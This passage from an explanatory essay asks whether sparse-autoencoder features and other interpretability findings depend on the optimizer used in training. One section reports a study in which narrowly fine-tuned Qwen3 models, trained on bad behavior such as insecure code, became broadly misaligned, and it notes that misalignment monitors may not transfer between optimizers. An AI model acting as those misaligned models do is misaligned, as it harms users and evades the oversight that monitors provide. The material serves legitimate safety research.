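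That result is an average over all tokens, but researchers often study what a latent does on the few tokens where it fires. Suppose a latent fires on 0.18% of tokens, the average for unstable latents, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5 nats, a large effect. The average loss over all tokens would rise by only 0.0009 nats. A latent for a rare but dangerous behavior could therefore look unimportant in this test.

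The reply also assumes that optimizer artifacts would be among the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained all 96 SAEs with one recipe, so the latents they call stable are only known to be stable under that recipe. Finding C in the table would have counted as stable if every run had used Adam.

Another reply is that single latents may vary, but the subspaces they span recur. This is good evidence that different runs respond to the same regions of activation space, but those regions are large. The effective rank of the unstable latents' directions was about 60% of the number of available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of the squared length of any direction, so only a much higher overlap is informative. Even a perfectly reproducible subspace supports only claims about the subspace.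 If one run divides it into "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents and another into "early in the week" and "weekday", we can't tell from the shared subspace which pair the model uses, if it uses either.

Intervention experiments provide the strongest reply to the artifact argument. If strengthening a latent makes a model talk about Paris and removing the latent stops this, the latent's direction has a causal effect, however the researcher found it. For claims about what a direction does, this fully answers the argument.

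A successful intervention on a latent's direction doesn't establish that the direction is a separate unit in the model. Suppose moving the activation vector along a feature $f_1$ changes some behavior in proportion to the distance moved. A latent that mixes $f_1$ equally with a perpendicular feature $f_2$ points along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt2$, so moving the same distance along it has 71% of the effect. The intervention succeeds even though the latent is a mixture. To detect the mixture, the researcher would also have to test the behavior that depends on $f_2$.

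Experiments by Ghosh and colleagues show that two dictionaries can be about equally useful for interventions while containing mostly different latents. One of their tests removes the latents associated with one class of text and checks that other classes are unaffected. On this test, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored close to a reference SAE trained on 500 million, yet only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference. In another test, which changes one attribute of a subject while leaving the others alone, a ReLU SAE scored 0.657 after 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks whenever a study treats individual latents as scientific objects.

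### Which claims are most exposed

Nobody has measured how often each type of claim changes with the optimizer, so the ranking below is a judgment based on how much of the dictionary has to be right for each claim to hold.

| Claim | What has to be right | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a feature | The dictionary includes every feature of that kind | Very high |
| The model has a certain number of features | The dictionary divides and covers them correctly | Very high |
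| A circuit of features performs a task | Every latent in the circuit and the links between them | High |
| Features have a certain geometry | The exact directions of many latents | High, especially for coordinate axes |
| A named feature exists | One latent | Low if common, higher if rare |
| Steering along a direction has an effect | The effect itself | Low |

**Absence.** An SAE can lack a latent for a feature the model has because of the seed, the dictionary size or the optimizer. Suppose Adam SAEs learn a latent for some feature in 30% of runs and Muon SAEs in 90%. Five Adam SAEs would all miss the feature about 17% of the time, but five Muon SAEs would all miss it only once in 100,000 times. A larger SAE doesn't always help. Peng and colleagues found broad features that became harder to find as the SAE grew, because it split them into narrower ones, but became easier to find again at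 still larger sizes. A linear probe for the property is a better test of absence because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. If the probe fails, that strengthens the claim that the model lacks the feature, but if it succeeds, the layer contains the information, though not necessarily as a feature the model uses.

Feature counts could be artifacts of the optimizer, because a count can't exceed the number of living latents. At a million latents, that number depended heavily on whether Wang, Ge and colleagues used Adam or SparseAdam. Counts also depend on how finely an SAE divides a topic. For example, one dictionary might divide apostrophes into three features, while another could divide them differently even if both covered all apostrophes. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of what the model uses, but relying on a count assumes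 the list is complete.

**Circuits.** A circuit explains a behavior through several latents that influence one another, so the risk that at least one is an artifact of the optimizer grows with the number of latents. If each of ten latents has an independent 90% chance of reappearing with another optimizer, all ten reappear only 35% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since common features tend to reappear together. A second dictionary might also contain an equivalent circuit made of different latents. Researchers can test this by looking for a circuit with the same function in an SAE trained with another optimizer, without requiring the same latents.

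**Geometry.** Claims about the angles between features depend on exact directions, which matching doesn't guarantee, since two latents can count as a match while pointing up to 46 degrees apart. Some geometric patterns probably come from the loss. Dorrell uses the loss to explain pairs of frequently firing latents that point in opposite directions, so these pairs should appear with any good optimizer. The geometric claim most at risk of being an optimizer artifact is that SAE features line up with individual coordinates of the residual stream, because Adam's updates depend on those coordinates. Training SAEs with Adam on rotated activation vectors would test this claim.

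**Named features.** A sensible description doesn't prove that a feature is real. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random, untrained weights, the latents' descriptions could still score highly on an automated test, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed. The content of a description is more informative than its score. GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone, so a description that mentions a word fragment warrants more checking than one about a grammatical construction. Nobody knows whether descriptions would also reveal a dependence on the optimizer.

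**Steering.** A successful steering experiment remains valid however the researcher chose the direction. But the interpretation of that direction, such as the claim that it represents only deception, could be an artifact of the optimizer.

### Results that may not transfer between models

A finding can pass all these tests and still not hold for other models. Much of the evidence about SAEs comes from GPT-2, Pythia and other models that predate Muon and were generally trained with Adam. If Muon-trained models store rare facts more strongly, as small experiments suggest, researchers may need to retest conclusions about which features a model represents strongly enough for an SAE to find.

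Pascanu and colleagues argue that optimizers change which solutions a network reaches. Besides the experiment on scrambled digits, they trained networks on one pair of digits at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. A network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering its learning rate didn't help. A network trained with Shampoo retained some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its hidden vectors for different digits were less similar to one another.

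They also argue that developers could choose an optimizer for the kind of solution it favors. For example, an update rule could multiply each weight's gradient by the weight's current size. A weight of 0.01 would then move 100 times less than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights would tend to stay small, so the network could end up with many weights near zero.

Pascanu and colleagues note, as an objection to their own position, that rewriting a network's weights in another form can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. In their example, writing each weight as a power of a new variable also makes small weights change more slowly. Whether an effect comes from the optimizer or the architecture therefore depends partly on how the network is described. The warning about transfer still holds, because changing either one could change the features. But experiments on such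 small networks don't show how large the changes would be in a language model.

### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

A 2026 study of emergent misalignment gives evidence from larger models. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated situations. Jason, working with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 on four datasets of narrow bad behavior, using four optimizers and two batch sizes. They used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

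The rate of misaligned behavior differed up to sevenfold between optimizers. Muon preserved the original behavior best, and Lion, which takes sign-based steps, damaged it most. Runs with lower training loss tended to produce more misaligned models, but the optimizers still differed when Jason compared them at equal training loss. Learning rate and batch size seemed to affect misalignment only by changing the final loss. In a separate comparison of 12 models from three families, size and family made little difference above a billion parameters.

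The singular values of the added matrices may partly explain this. Adam and Lion concentrated the change in a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly over many. To test whether this matters, Jason added a penalty that favored more even singular values. The penalty substantially reduced misalignment for Adam and Lion while barely increasing training loss, and it eliminated the misalignment that Adam had produced on insecure code. This experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the suspected cause directly.

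SGD doesn't fit this explanation. It concentrated the change the most, yet its models stayed more aligned than the others, and the penalty made them less aligned. The SGD runs also had far higher training losses, so those models had learned less of the bad behavior. SGD was the only optimizer tested without momentum, which may also explain the difference. Lion with the penalty still produced much more misalignment than Muon, so the singular values can't be the whole explanation.

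The optimizers mostly ran with default settings, so tuning those settings could shrink the sevenfold difference. The study covers supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, and its results may not hold for reinforcement learning or pretraining. Jason notes that the standard measure of emergent misalignment has known flaws.

The fine-tuned models do behave differently, so none of this makes an SAE finding an artifact. But findings may not transfer between optimizers. Earlier work found that a change along very few directions is enough to cause emergent misalignment. If the models in such work were fine-tuned with Adam, a monitor built around those directions might work less well on a model fine-tuned with Muon. Jason's study measured behavior and singular values but didn't compare features, so this is still untested.

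### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Researchers could avoid artifacts of the SAE's optimizer by not using an SAE. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that a network's own neurons, the hidden units of its feed-forward layers, are readable enough to study directly. The network itself defines these neurons, so two researchers who examine the same model have the same list, with no seed or optimizer to choose.

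Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an early image classifier whose last layer seemed to mix unrelated things. Interpretability researchers, including Cammarata, had attributed this to superposition. Cammarata now blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools, which made the result look worse. After architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

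Cammarata also reinterprets neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. A neuron known for responding to both cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which no longer contains the sequence "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

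According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology press summary, Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. The ten neurons remained readable but responded more broadly, with one responding to curves at ten angles. The superposition hypothesis predicts that such a layer would pack in unrelated features. Leiphone also reports that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. If that held for language models, some apparent features would be products of the SAE method, regardless of the optimizer.

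The improvement in InceptionV1 is evidence about architecture only if the optimizer stayed the same. It may not have, since Google trained the original InceptionV1 with SGD and newer image models are usually trained with AdamW. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt found that Adam gave more selective filters than SGD in small image classifiers. Training the improved architecture with SGD, Adam and Muon would show how much of the readability comes from the architecture and how much from the optimizer. Studying neurons directly avoids any effect of the SAE's optimizer, but the model's optimizer still affects the neurons.

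In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a recent mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated roles. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that using neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

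Critics doubt that readable neurons make a network understandable. According to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

The number of neurons involved is a more specific difficulty. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, so researchers would have to group the neurons. If they used a trained model to find the groups, its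 optimizer could affect which groups it found.
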